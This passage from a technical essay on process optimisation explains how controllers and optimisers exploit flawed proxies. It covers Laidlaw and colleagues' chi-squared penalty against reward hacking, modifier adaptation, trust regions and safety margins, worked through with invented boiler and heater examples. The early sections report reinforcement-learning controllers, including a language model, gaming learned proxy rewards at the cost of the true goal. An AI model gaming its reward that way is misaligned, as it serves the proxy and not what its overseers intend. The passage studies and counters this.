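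At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that for each extra visit they prevented. Many people would still prefer the larger networks because they kept the patient safer. Pan and colleagues count this result as a failure only because they defined the true reward as cost.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator but reverses the rewards, so the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. A controller trained on the proxy alone fails severely, scoring −599,000 on the true reward. The reference controller, a network trained to imitate a PID loop, scores −72,600.

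### A penalty for leaving familiar conditions

Reward hacking usually means that a controller scores well on a proxy and badly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to a reference policy, such as the existing controller. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

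The definition suits a plant because it measures a proxy's quality under a particular way of running the process. It also covers learned models. If a soft sensor's average squared error under the old controller is at most 10% of the variance of the real quantity, then Laidlaw and colleagues' result gives r ≥ 0.9 under that controller, but it doesn't bound r under a new one.

They then prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let ΔP and ΔT be the changes in proxy and true reward relative to the reference policy, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

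ΔT ≥ [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

(new frequency / reference frequency) − 1

Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some unusual condition and r is 0.9. A new policy that spends 2% of its time there has a χ² of about 0.01, and a proxy gain above 0.04 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. A policy that spends half its time there has a χ² of about 24 and needs a proxy gain above 2.1 standard deviations for the same guarantee. If the reference policy never visits a condition, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, so no proxy gain guarantees a true gain.

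The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is larger when the correlation is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's.

A simpler penalty would compare only the actions chosen in each state, but small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time ends up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, if 100 litres flow into a tank each minute and 99 flow out, the valve looks almost right, but the tank gains 1,440 litres in a day. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of penalties based on actions alone, none can guarantee an improvement.

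The experiments tested the penalties in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, its proxy registers every tomato as watered, much as a bad sensor would. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best λ for each penalty, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
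| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

With the penalty on states and actions, policies trained on the same flawed proxies beat the reference policy in every environment. They achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the epidemic simulator. Perhaps the better policies there differ too much from the reference policy for any such penalty to allow them.

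Two features of the experiment favour the method. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That makes sense for testing a remedy, but it means the experiment can't show how often one is needed. They also chose the best λ using the true reward, and a plant that could measure the true reward often enough to do this would have little need for the proxy.

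In the full traffic results, setting the penalty weight λ too low did much more harm than setting it too high, so an engineer who has to guess is safer guessing high. The median score was −1.15 at the best λ and −1.38 at two and a half times that value. At a quarter of the best λ, it was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.

In a fifth test, the proxy was itself a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model to score highly on a small network that predicts human preferences, and treated the score from a larger network of the same kind as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The larger network was not fully reliable, because enough optimisation could exploit it too. Karwowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the same kind of rise and fall was milder when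 the learned proxy was larger or had more training data.

### Searching a fixed model for the best design

Learned proxies are the normal case in design. An engineer has a table of past designs with their measured scores, fits a model to it, and searches the model for a better design without testing anything along the way. *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes the usual method, which repeatedly changes a design x in the direction that raises the predicted score r̂ fastest:

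x_new = x + ε × (gradient of r̂ at x)

where ε sets the size of the step. In a benchmark, a trusted simulator or a set of measurements then scores the chosen designs. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the need for accurate estimates beyond the recorded data.

Here the number of steps acts as the optimisation pressure. If the fitted model resembles the straight line for the invented boiler, its prediction improves with every step, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

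This kind of search does not always go wrong. *Design-Bench* (2022) compared existing methods on a common set of design tasks and found that simple ones, including plain gradient ascent, did comparatively well. It therefore called for more careful tuning and comparison of methods. It also listed an open problem, which is how to choose a method's settings without access to the true score. An engineer has the same problem when deciding how many steps to take.

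Benchmarks have since begun to test for it. SOO-Bench (2025) evaluates both the methods' stability and the quality of their designs. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses four of its tasks, all spacecraft trajectories to Saturn, Mercury or the comet 67P. The Saturn task has 22 variables and aims to minimise the total change in velocity needed to reach the planet. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still uses plain gradient ascent as a standard baseline, alongside models that deliberately underestimate scores outside the data and methods that pull designs back towards the data.

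### A controller tuned in the wrong simulator

Pan, Laidlaw and their colleagues tested their controllers only in the simulators used for training, so their experiments can't show the effects of plant-model mismatch. Steege and colleagues worked on a real waste incinerator, where a network trained only on records failed so badly that they cancelled its trial. But they compared finished controllers rather than increasing the optimisation in steps, so their trial can't show where the true result would have started to worsen.

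An invented example shows what such a test might find. A controller corrects an error y, say a temperature's distance from its setpoint, by taking the action u = −ky. Each action changes the error by g × u, so every step multiplies the error by 1 − gk. Starting from an error of 1, the sum of all the squared errors is

1 / (1 − (1 − gk)²)

as long as the errors shrink. The simulator assumes g = 1. The table shows what happens as training in the simulator raises k, for three plants that respond differently from the simulator.

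| k | Simulator (g = 1) | Plant with g = 0.5 | Plant with g = 1.8 | Plant with g = 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 5.26 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 2.78 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 1.19 | 1.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 2.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.78 | Errors grow without limit |

In the simulator, performance improves with every increase in k up to 1. The plant that responds half as strongly also improves at every step, but tuning stops before k reaches the higher value that would be best for that plant. The plant with g = 1.8 improves until k is a little below 0.6, then gets worse because each correction overshoots. The plant with g = 2.2 becomes unstable at k = 1, the setting that is perfect in the simulator.

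The final increase in k, from 0.8 to 1, lowers the simulated cost by only 0.04, but it makes a working controller dangerous in the most responsive plant.

Engineers who know only that g lies between 0.5 and 2.2 could train the controller on that whole range and choose the k with the lowest worst-case cost. This is k = 0.74, which keeps the cost at or below 1.66. If they knew g exactly, they could reduce the cost to 1 in any of these plants. Measuring how strongly the real plant responds could therefore lower the cost by up to 0.66, and more training in the simulator cannot provide that measurement.

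## Can fresh measurements from the plant correct an optimiser whose model is wrong?

The controller in the last example became dangerous because nobody had measured how strongly the real plant responds. Real-time optimisation, the layer that looks for the most profitable setpoints, collects such measurements as it runs. A model predicts the plant's cost and limits once it has settled, an optimiser picks the setpoints with the best predicted cost, and the lower control loops carry them out. When the plant has settled again, its instruments measure the actual result, and the software uses it to correct its calculation. The cycle then repeats, on a time-scale of hours to days (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020, *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*).

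Whether this rescues a wrong model depends on what the software corrects.

### A perfect fit at the wrong setpoint

The traditional method is to adjust the model's parameters until its predictions match the latest measurements, then optimise the refitted model. Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin (2008) write in *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization* that this can reach the plant's optimum in a single cycle if the model has the right structure and the data determine its parameters. If the structure is wrong, they say where the method ends up is "anybody's guess".

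Refitting a wrong model to fresh measurements can increase the loss, as the invented boiler shows. Its true loss is lowest at 1.84% oxygen. Suppose engineers model the loss as ax, where x is the oxygen percentage, and refit a after every measurement. At 3% oxygen the loss is 1.51, so a is 0.50. The line slopes upwards for any positive a, so the optimiser chooses the lowest oxygen allowed, 0.5%. The measured loss there is 5.98, and refitting gives a = 11.96. The model now matches the measurement exactly, but the optimiser still chooses 0.5%, so the loss stays at about four times its starting value.

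The fit matched the size of the loss, but the optimiser also depends on the sign of its slope. At 0.5% oxygen the refitted model has a slope of +11.96, while the true slope is −13.8. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (Mandur and Budman, 2015) describes this as the worst case for the two-step method. A model with the wrong structure needs different parameters at each operating point. The refitted parameters can reverse the predicted slope, so the optimiser moves away from the optimum or stops short of it.

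*Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) uses a formal test from Forbes and Marlin for whether a model is good enough. A model is adequate if the plant's true optimum is also a local minimum of the problem the optimiser solves, so that a scheme started there can stay there. The model ax fails this test. At the best setting, 1.84% oxygen, the refitted a is 0.61, so the line still slopes upwards and the optimiser moves away at once.

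A model can be adequate without predicting accurately everywhere, but adequacy is hard to check because nobody knows where the plant's optimum is. Chachuat and colleagues point out that too few adjustable parameters can produce a false optimum, but that estimating more parameters requires more varied data. Marchetti (2009), in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization*, says the two-step method works well when there is little structural mismatch and the plant's conditions vary enough to reveal the parameters, but that these requirements are rarely both met in practice.

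### Correcting the optimiser's problem

Modifier adaptation adds corrections to the model's predicted cost and limits so that their values and slopes match the plant's at the current setpoints. It does not change the model's parameters.

As before, J(u) is the written cost at setpoints u, and Ĵ(u) is the model's prediction of it. Each limit has the form G(u) ≤ 0, and Ĝ(u) is the model's prediction of G(u). One cycle runs as follows.

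1. Run the plant at the current setpoints, u_k, until it settles, and measure J and each G.
2. Estimate their gradients, ∇J and ∇G, which say how much each would change if each setpoint moved slightly.
3. Work out the corrections, called modifiers:

   ε_J = J(u_k) − Ĵ(u_k) and λ_J = ∇J(u_k) − ∇Ĵ(u_k)

   ε_G = G(u_k) − Ĝ(u_k) and λ_G = ∇G(u_k) − ∇Ĝ(u_k)

4. Choose the next setpoints by minimising

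   Ĵ(u) + ε_J + λ_J · (u − u_k)

   subject to Ĝ(u) + ε_G + λ_G · (u − u_k) ≤ 0 for every limit.

The corrections to the limits affect the optimiser's choice, but the constant ε_J does not, because it adds the same amount to every option. Suppose a heater's outlet must stay below 600°C. At the current fuel flow, the model predicts 580°C and a rise of 5°C for each extra unit of fuel, but the plant is at 590°C and gains 8°C per unit. An optimiser set to maximise fuel flow would do the following.

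| Corrections to the limit | Extra fuel it allows | Temperature reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 units | 622°C |
| Value only (ε_G) | 2 units | 606°C |
| Value and slope (ε_G and λ_G) | 1.25 units | 600°C |

Correcting only the values is common in industry, according to Chachuat and colleagues, and it makes sense when the model's parameters are only slightly off. Failing to track the active limits then costs money in proportion to the error, while missing the best point along those limits costs a much smaller amount, proportional to the error squared.

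Now suppose the full scheme settles, meaning that the optimiser recommends the setpoints the plant is already using. The standard first-order test for an optimum, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, requires a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 for each limit such that

G_i ≤ 0, μ_i G_i = 0 and ∇J + Σ μ_i ∇G_i = 0

The optimality conditions require that the plant crosses no limit and that, to first order, any small move that lowers the cost would cross a limit the plant is already touching. They depend only on the values of the limits and the slopes of the cost and limits. At the settling point the corrected problem has the same values and slopes as the plant, so that point meets the conditions for both or for neither, even if the model is wrong everywhere else.

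A point can pass this test without being a minimum, since the slope is also zero at a maximum. The model must still be adequate, but this is now much easier to achieve because the first-order conditions match automatically, which leaves only a condition on curvature. When no limit is active, the model must curve upwards at the plant's optimum so that the optimiser finds a minimum there. Marchetti and colleagues note that engineers can guarantee adequacy by using a model that curves upwards everywhere, even if that means replacing a more realistic one.

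### Short steps that shrink after a bad prediction

All of this assumes that the scheme settles, but it may not. It doesn't for the boiler with the straight-line model 0.5x, even when the slope is measured exactly. At 3% oxygen the true slope is 0.47, so the corrected line still slopes upwards and the optimiser jumps to 0.5%. The slope there is −13.8, so the corrected line now slopes downwards and the optimiser jumps to the highest oxygen allowed, say 6%. At 6% the slope is positive again, so it jumps back. The boiler alternates for ever between a loss of 5.98 at 0.5% and a loss of 3.00 at 6%.

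A common remedy is a filter, which moves the plant only a fraction K of the way to the recommended setpoints. With K = 0.2, the boiler's setpoint moves from 3% to 2.5%, 2.1% and then 1.78%, which is close to the optimum. The slope then changes sign and the next move takes the setpoint back to 2.62%, so the swings are smaller than without the filter but continue.

The oxygen setting can settle if the model has some curvature. Suppose the engineers use 0.5x + 0.5x², which predicts a loss of 6.0 at 3% oxygen, where the real loss is 1.51. With modifiers, the successive settings are 3, 2.53, 2.12, 1.87 and 1.84%, so the optimiser reaches the optimum even though the model predicts the loss badly. If they use 0.25x² for the second term instead, the flatter curve makes the optimiser overshoot, and the boiler's oxygen level swings between roughly 1.6% and 2.4% without settling.

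Bunin (2014), in *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks*, traces the trouble to two features of the basic scheme. It searches the whole range of setpoints, including regions where a local correction means nothing, and one bad step can undo all the earlier progress. Numerical optimisers have long dealt with both problems by using a trust region, a zone around the best point found so far that the next step may not leave. After each trial the method computes

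ratio = actual fall in cost / predicted fall in cost

If the ratio is high, the trial point becomes the new centre and the zone may grow. If it is too low, the plant returns to the old centre and the zone shrinks. A smooth function is closer to its tangent over shorter distances, so shrinking the zone eventually makes the predictions accurate enough for a step to succeed. Bunin shows that adding these rules to modifier adaptation makes the slope of the plant's cost tend to zero at the accepted points. The proof covers problems without constraints and assumes exact measurements and a smooth plant cost with bounded curvature and a lower bound.

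The boiler example uses the straight-line model, a first step of 0.5 and a rule that accepts any ratio of at least 0.1. The loss starts at 1.511.

| Trial (oxygen, %) | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall | Ratio | Loss at the trial point | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 → 2.5 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.94 | 1.289 | Accepted |
| 2.5 → 2 | 0.202 | 0.154 | 0.76 | 1.135 | Accepted |
| 2 → 1.5 | 0.082 | −0.086 | −1.05 | 1.220 | Rejected, step halved |
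| 2 → 1.75 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 1.127 | Accepted |

The ratio had already fallen on the second step, a sign that the straight-line approximation was becoming less accurate. At 1.75% the measured slope is −0.13, so the scheme reverses direction and tries 2% again. It rejects 2%, halves the step and reaches 1.875%, where the loss is 1.122, compared with the best possible loss of 1.121.

With a single setting to adjust, this method is hardly better than what the operators did in the earlier example, which was to lower the oxygen in steps of 0.25 until the loss rose. Slopes and models are useful when there are several settings, because there are too many directions to try one by one.

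### The reactor with a missing reaction

Researchers often test these methods on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated stirred tank fed with two substances, A and B. The simulated plant has three reactions, but the optimiser's model has only two and leaves out the intermediate substance C.

| Simulated plant | Model |
| --- | --- |
| A + B → C | A + 2B → P + E |
| B + C → P + E | A + B + P → G |
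| C + P → G | |

The optimiser sets the flow of B and the reactor's temperature. In del Rio Chanona and colleagues' version, a unit of P is worth 1,043.38 and a unit of E 20.92, while a unit of A costs 79.23 and a unit of B 118.34. Unreacted A may make up at most 12% of the outlet by mass, and the by-product G at most 8%.

The model's reaction rates are adjustable, and once they are fitted, the model predicts the concentrations very well. Marchetti and colleagues report that the two-step method still fails to reach the plant's optimum, while all six variants of modifier adaptation in their survey reach it, differing mainly in speed. Since the methods were tested with the same model and plant, this is fairly strong evidence that the two-step method fails because of what it corrects.

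Del Rio Chanona and colleagues tried a version with a trust region. It replaces the linear corrections with a Gaussian process (a learned model that also estimates its own uncertainty) fitted to the differences between plant and model. They ran the search 30 times with different random measurement noise. Every run came close to the optimum within 7 to 11 cycles, although the searches crossed the limits several times on the way. Some runs ended at setpoints noticeably far from the best ones, because the profit barely changes along one of the limits and the noise hid the difference.

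The same paper tests whether the optimiser needs a physical model at all, using a simulated bioreactor in which blue-green algae make a pigment. The optimiser chooses the light and the nitrate feed for six stages of each batch, 12 settings in all. The physical model is wrong because it omits the slowing of growth under too much light. When the optimiser started from this model, all eight runs came close to the optimum within 25 to 40 batches. Without any physical model, some runs succeeded after 20 batches, but others were still far from the optimum after 50.

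Each batch lasts 240 hours, so 25 to 40 batches in a single reactor would take 250 to 400 days, not counting the 13 batches that supplied the first data. The simulation also kept the plant unchanged, and a real reactor is unlikely to stay unchanged for a year.

### What a slope costs to measure

Instruments can't measure the gradient of a plant's cost directly, so it has to be estimated. The simplest way is to move each setpoint slightly in turn, wait for the plant to settle, and divide the change in cost by the size of the move. A plant with two setpoints needs three settled runs per cycle, and one with 12 needs 13. Marchetti and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using the method. Most of the applications they list have fewer than five inputs. Five of these applications were experiments on real equipment, four in laboratories and one on an industrial leaching process.

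Noise makes small moves unreliable, and curvature does the same for large ones. For a single setpoint moved by h, the error bound in Marchetti and colleagues' review reduces to

error in slope ≤ dh/2 + δ/h

where d is the largest curvature of the cost over the interval and δ is the width of the band in which repeated readings fall. Suppose readings of the boiler's loss are good to within ±0.05, so δ = 0.1. Moving up from 2% oxygen, d is 0.84. The best choice of h is then about 0.49, and the error can still be as large as 0.41. The true slope at 2% is 0.16, so one pair of readings can't guarantee even its sign. For that, the readings would have to be good to within about ±0.008, or the operators would have to average many of them.

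A change in the plant between two readings causes a similar error. If poorer fuel raises the loss by 0.1 while the operators move the oxygen by 0.1, the estimated slope is wrong by 1.

The software can save runs by estimating slopes from setpoints it has already visited, but these get closer together as it approaches the optimum, and noise then hides the differences between their results. Some versions therefore keep each new setpoint far enough from the previous ones to be informative. They give up a little performance to learn what an action does, as the staff did when they tossed a coin in Box's reactor. Another version measures slopes only in the directions where the model's errors matter most. It reduced a power-generating kite's 40 inputs to 2, but the result is optimal only in the chosen directions.

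These drawbacks can reverse the ranking of the methods. Chachuat and colleagues cite a comparison that scored methods on both speed and sensitivity to noise, and found that the plain two-step method could do better than a scheme that corrects slopes. For a plant with noisy instruments and a roughly correct model, refitting may well be the sensible choice.

Waiting for the plant to settle is slow, but acting before it settles is risky. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) simulates a controller that continuously follows the slope of the cost (y² − 1)², which has two equally good minima at y = −1 and y = 1. If the plant responded instantly, the controller would end at 1. The simulated plant oscillates before it settles, so the controller keeps reacting to the effects of its earlier moves. Depending on how aggressively it acts,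 it ends at 1, ends at −1 or diverges.

### Limits crossed on the way

Modifier adaptation is guaranteed to respect the plant's limits only once it has settled, not at the setpoints it tries first. A trust region doesn't change this, because the ratio includes the actual objective value at the new setpoints, which can only be measured by running the plant there. The boiler ran at 1.5% oxygen before the scheme rejected that setting. If the first step had been 2.5 instead of 0.5, the boiler would have run at 0.5% oxygen, with a loss of 5.98, before the scheme rejected that setting.

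How much this matters depends on the limit. Hauswirth and colleagues distinguish thermal limits, which equipment can often exceed for a while, from limits whose violation would immediately destabilise or destroy the system. Trial and rejection may be acceptable for thermal limits, but the scheme needs some other protection against violating the second kind during the search.

If instruments can quickly measure a quantity that must stay within a limit, a lower control loop can hold it steady while the optimiser adjusts everything else. Engineers can also keep a safety margin and reduce it as measurements accumulate, or use pessimistic estimates of the limits. Marchetti and colleagues report that one such method, which bounds how fast a limited quantity can change, often makes progress unacceptably slow. They describe choosing the step size when both safety and speed matter as a problem that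 was still open in 2016.

### What no measurement of the cost can fix

The gap between the true cost J* and the model's prediction Ĵ is the sum of J* − J, where J is the written cost, and J − Ĵ. Modifier adaptation addresses only the second part. It assumes that J can be calculated from plant measurements, and it has no information about anything J omits.

In the furnace example, J leaves out tube wear, so measurements from each cycle would correctly show that a hotter furnace is more profitable by this measure, and the scheme would settle at the temperature limit. Adding wear to J would help only if someone could measure it in time. If the damage takes six months to show, an optimiser that runs once a day will complete about 180 cycles before the first useful reading.

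A similar problem arises when the "measurement" comes from a soft sensor, such as the one fitted to a year of records at 12 barg. If the optimiser lowers the pressure and computes ε and λ from the sensor's estimates, the corrections make the model agree with the sensor, but the real composition may differ. The KKT argument still holds, but for the estimated purity rather than the real purity.

This fault is easier to repair than the furnace's. Real-time optimisation waits for the plant to settle anyway, so there may be time to take a laboratory sample at each new setpoint and compute the corrections from it. Estimating the slope for a single setpoint takes at least two samples, which must be precise enough to show the effect of a small move.

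## Which constraints keep an optimiser where its model is reliable, and when do they fail?

Laboratory samples and settled runs correct an optimiser only after the plant has tried a setting. A constraint rules settings out beforehand, so it can prevent damage. To set one, engineers need some information about where the danger starts, and they often take it from the same records they used to build the model.

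### Bounds on each action

The simplest constraint gives every action its own lowest and highest value:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

A limit on the optimiser's actions contains no prediction, so the software can enforce it exactly even if the model is wrong everywhere. However, keeping the actions within the limit doesn't guarantee their result.

In the invented boiler, the model predicts a loss of 0.5x at x% oxygen, so the optimiser always chooses the lowest oxygen level it is allowed. A bound of 3%, where the records stop, is safe, but the true loss there is 1.51, about a third more than the best possible loss of 1.12. Lowering the bound to 1% cuts the predicted loss from 1.50 to 0.50 but raises the true loss to 2.14. Any bound between about 1.25% and 3% would give a lower true loss than the 3% bound, but the records don't show where that range ends. To go below 3% with confidence, an engineer would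 need outside information, such as a combustion test on the burner.

Separate bounds also allow bad combinations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a burner has run on 50 to 100 units of fuel, always with 10 to 12 units of air per unit of fuel, so its air flow has ranged from 500 to 1,200. An optimiser that stays within both ranges may still choose 100 units of fuel with 500 of air, which is half the lowest air-to-fuel ratio the burner has run at.

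*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier work bounds each input separately. This suits a model trained on simulations that cover a regular grid, but industrial records usually don't fill the whole box defined by those bounds.

### Keeping combinations inside the records

A tighter limit is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions it is the outline of a string pulled tight around pins. It takes the form of a list of linear limits,

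Ax + b ≤ 0

where x holds the model's inputs. For the burner, two of these limits are that air must be at least 10 times the fuel and at most 12 times the fuel, which excludes the bad corner.

Every point in the convex hull is a weighted average of settings at which the plant has run. If the plant has run in two separate regimes, the hull also includes the settings between them, where it has not run. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore call staying inside the hull necessary but not sufficient for a reliable prediction.

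They also use a one-class classifier, a model that learns the outline of the data from valid examples alone. It accepts a point x if

Σ α_i exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²) − ρ ≥ 0

Each x_i is a recorded point near the edge of the data, α_i is its weight, and ρ is the score needed to pass. A point scores well if it is close to many of these examples, and γ sets how near it must be to count as close.

The choice of γ matters a great deal. Suppose a plant has run only at 0 and 4 on some scale, so the classifier has two examples with a weight of 0.5 each. With γ = 1, the examples score 0.50 and the midpoint scores 0.02, so the classifier rejects the midpoint. With γ = 0.01, the examples score 0.93 and the midpoint 0.96. The classifier then rates a setting the plant has never used as more familiar than the two it has. A very large γ has the opposite fault, and rejects almost everything except the recorded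 points themselves. (The paper's text describes large and small γ the other way round, but its formula implies this.)

To compare the two limits, Schweidtmann and colleagues generated eight sets of two-dimensional data with different shapes and calculated a known test function at each point. They trained a small neural network on each set and searched for the lowest predicted value inside each limit. The table gives the network's error at the point the search found.

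| Shape of the data | Error inside the convex hull | Error inside the classifier's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the banana, the search inside the hull chose a point in the empty space in the bend, where the network predicted −5.2. The function's true value there is about +3.3, compared with −4.4 at the point chosen inside the classifier's limit.

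The plain box is more worrying because it has no hole or bend. Random noise had pushed a few points outside the main block, and the hull stretched to include them and the thinly covered space around them. The classifier can leave outliers out because its settings allow up to 3% of the examples to fall outside its boundary.

The classifier is slower to fit and harder to tune than the hull, so the paper proposes a test for whether the hull is adequate. The test links points within a set distance of each other, then increases that distance and looks for gaps that persist. If it finds holes or separate clusters, the engineer trains a classifier, and otherwise uses the hull. But the test can't detect a bend, so the banana passed, as the oval did. An engineer who followed the procedure exactly would use the hull for the banana, the case with the largest error.

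Schweidtmann and colleagues then applied the classifier to about 10,000 records from a sulphur recovery unit at Priolo in Italy. The unit works best when its tail gas has two parts of hydrogen sulphide to one of sulphur dioxide, and the optimiser could adjust one air flow to achieve this. It found a flow at which the model predicted a deviation of 0.000013 from that ratio. They had no physical model of the unit to test the flow on, so the true deviation is unknown.

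A limit of this kind also does nothing about a wrong effect learned inside the covered region, as in Box's reactor.

### A limit on a prediction needs a margin

Some constraints limit outcomes, such as a requirement that a heater's outlet stay below 600°C. If a model predicts the outlet temperature as T̂(u), the obvious constraint is T̂(u) ≤ 600.

An optimum often lies on a limit, since profit usually rises with heater temperature up to that limit. If the limit is 600°C, the optimiser will choose a setting where the predicted temperature is exactly 600°C. When the prediction errors are symmetric around zero, the real temperature is above the limit about half the time, so a model that is right on average is not nearly good enough to keep the heater below 600°C.

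The usual answer is to subtract a safety margin:

T̂(u) ≤ 600 − rσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and r depends on the risk the operator will accept. For normally distributed errors and a 5% risk, r is 1.645. With σ = 5°C, the margin is 8.2°C and the optimiser must keep the prediction at or below 591.8°C.

The errors may not be normal. Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, use a formula that holds for any distribution with the given mean and standard deviation:

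r = √((1 − risk)/risk)

| Accepted risk | Margin if errors are normal | Margin for any distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.4°C | 15.0°C |
| 5% | 8.2°C | 21.8°C |
| 1% | 11.6°C | 49.7°C |
| 0.5% | 12.9°C | 70.5°C |

In the previous section's heater, each extra unit of fuel raised the temperature by 8°C, so a margin of 8.2°C takes about one extra unit and a margin of 21.8°C takes almost three. Engineers are understandably tempted to save fuel by picking a smaller r by trial and error, but Petsagkourakis and colleagues point out that this voids the guarantee.

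Both formulas also depend on the right σ. If the standard deviation outside the familiar conditions is really 10°C, a margin of 8.2°C leaves a risk of about 21% even if the errors are normally distributed.

A 5% daily risk that a heater crosses its limit means about 18 crossings a year if the model's error changes from day to day. If the error is a fixed fault in the model, 19 heaters in 20 never cross the limit and the other crosses it every day.

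Searching over many settings raises the risk further. Suppose 20 candidate settings would each take the heater just over 600°C, and all of them earn more than any safe setting. Each has a 5% chance of passing the temperature limit because the model underestimates its temperature. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the optimiser will then choose an unsafe setting. Bringing the overall risk back to 5% requires raising the margin to 14.0°C, or to about 19.4°C with 1,000 such candidates. These figures overstate the risk for a smooth model, because neighbouring settings share most of their error, but searching more candidates still raises it.

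The optimiser's curse therefore applies to a learned limit as much as to a learned cost. The predicted temperature is a proxy for the real one, and the optimiser gains whenever it finds a setting where the prediction is too low. The score from the classifier in the last section is also a proxy, for whether the model is reliable. If the predicted cost is lower outside the covered region, the optimiser will tend to find settings there that the classifier wrongly accepts.

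### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Instead of a sharp boundary, an engineer can charge the optimiser for uncertainty. It then minimises

Ĵ(u) + κσ(u)

where Ĵ is the predicted cost, σ(u) is the model's own estimate of its error at u, and κ is a weight.

This penalty limits how much the optimiser can raise the true cost J, provided J never differs from Ĵ by more than κσ(u). Let u₀ be a setting the plant already uses. The true cost at the chosen setting is at most its penalised cost, which is no more than the penalised cost of u₀ because the optimiser minimises penalised cost. The penalised cost of u₀ is at most J(u₀) + 2κσ(u₀). The true cost at the chosen setting can therefore exceed J(u₀) by at most 2κσ(u₀), which is small if the plant has often run at u₀.

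All of this depends on σ(u) accurately measuring the model's uncertainty. Engineers often estimate it with an ensemble. They train several models on different samples of the records and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. Schweidtmann and colleagues cite earlier work that rejected designs on which such models disagreed.

This can fail in the invented boiler. Suppose the engineers have 100 readings spread evenly between 3% and 6% oxygen, with a scatter of 0.05, and fit many straight lines to resampled versions of the readings. At 0.5% oxygen, the lines' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.024. Their average prediction is about 0.26 and the true loss is 5.98, so the error is about 240 times the standard deviation. The penalty would need a weight of about 92 before 3% oxygen looked better than 0.5%.

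The fitted lines agree because they all share the same straight-line form. Parabolas fitted to the same readings would spread out more, by about 0.12, but their error would still be nearly 50 times that. The ensemble measures how much the fit depends on which readings went into it. None of the readings shows the upturn, so resampling them cannot reveal it.

The sign of the penalty also matters. Methods that use trials to learn about the plant often subtract the uncertainty term from the predicted cost, so that the optimiser tries unfamiliar settings that might turn out well. Petsagkourakis and colleagues score the cost optimistically in this way but treat the limits pessimistically. That seems sensible when a poor batch only wastes money but crossing a limit does damage.

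### Trying only settings that look safe

Safe optimisation starts from a setting known to be safe and expands outwards. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity g that must not exceed zero, with mean m(u) and standard deviation σ(u). The optimiser may try u only if

m(u) + rσ(u) ≤ 0

Each trial gives a new measurement, which reduces the uncertainty nearby and usually admits a few more settings.

A simple example uses a fixed bound on the slope instead of statistics. Suppose the boiler's loss must never exceed 2, and engineers know it changes by at most S per percentage point of oxygen. After measuring a loss J, they can safely change the oxygen level by up to (2 − J)/S percentage points. The true slope never exceeds 14 in the permitted range, so S = 14 is a valid bound, and it allows a first step of 0.035 points from 3% oxygen. The loss stays within the limit, and the engineers reach the best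 setting in about 24 trials.

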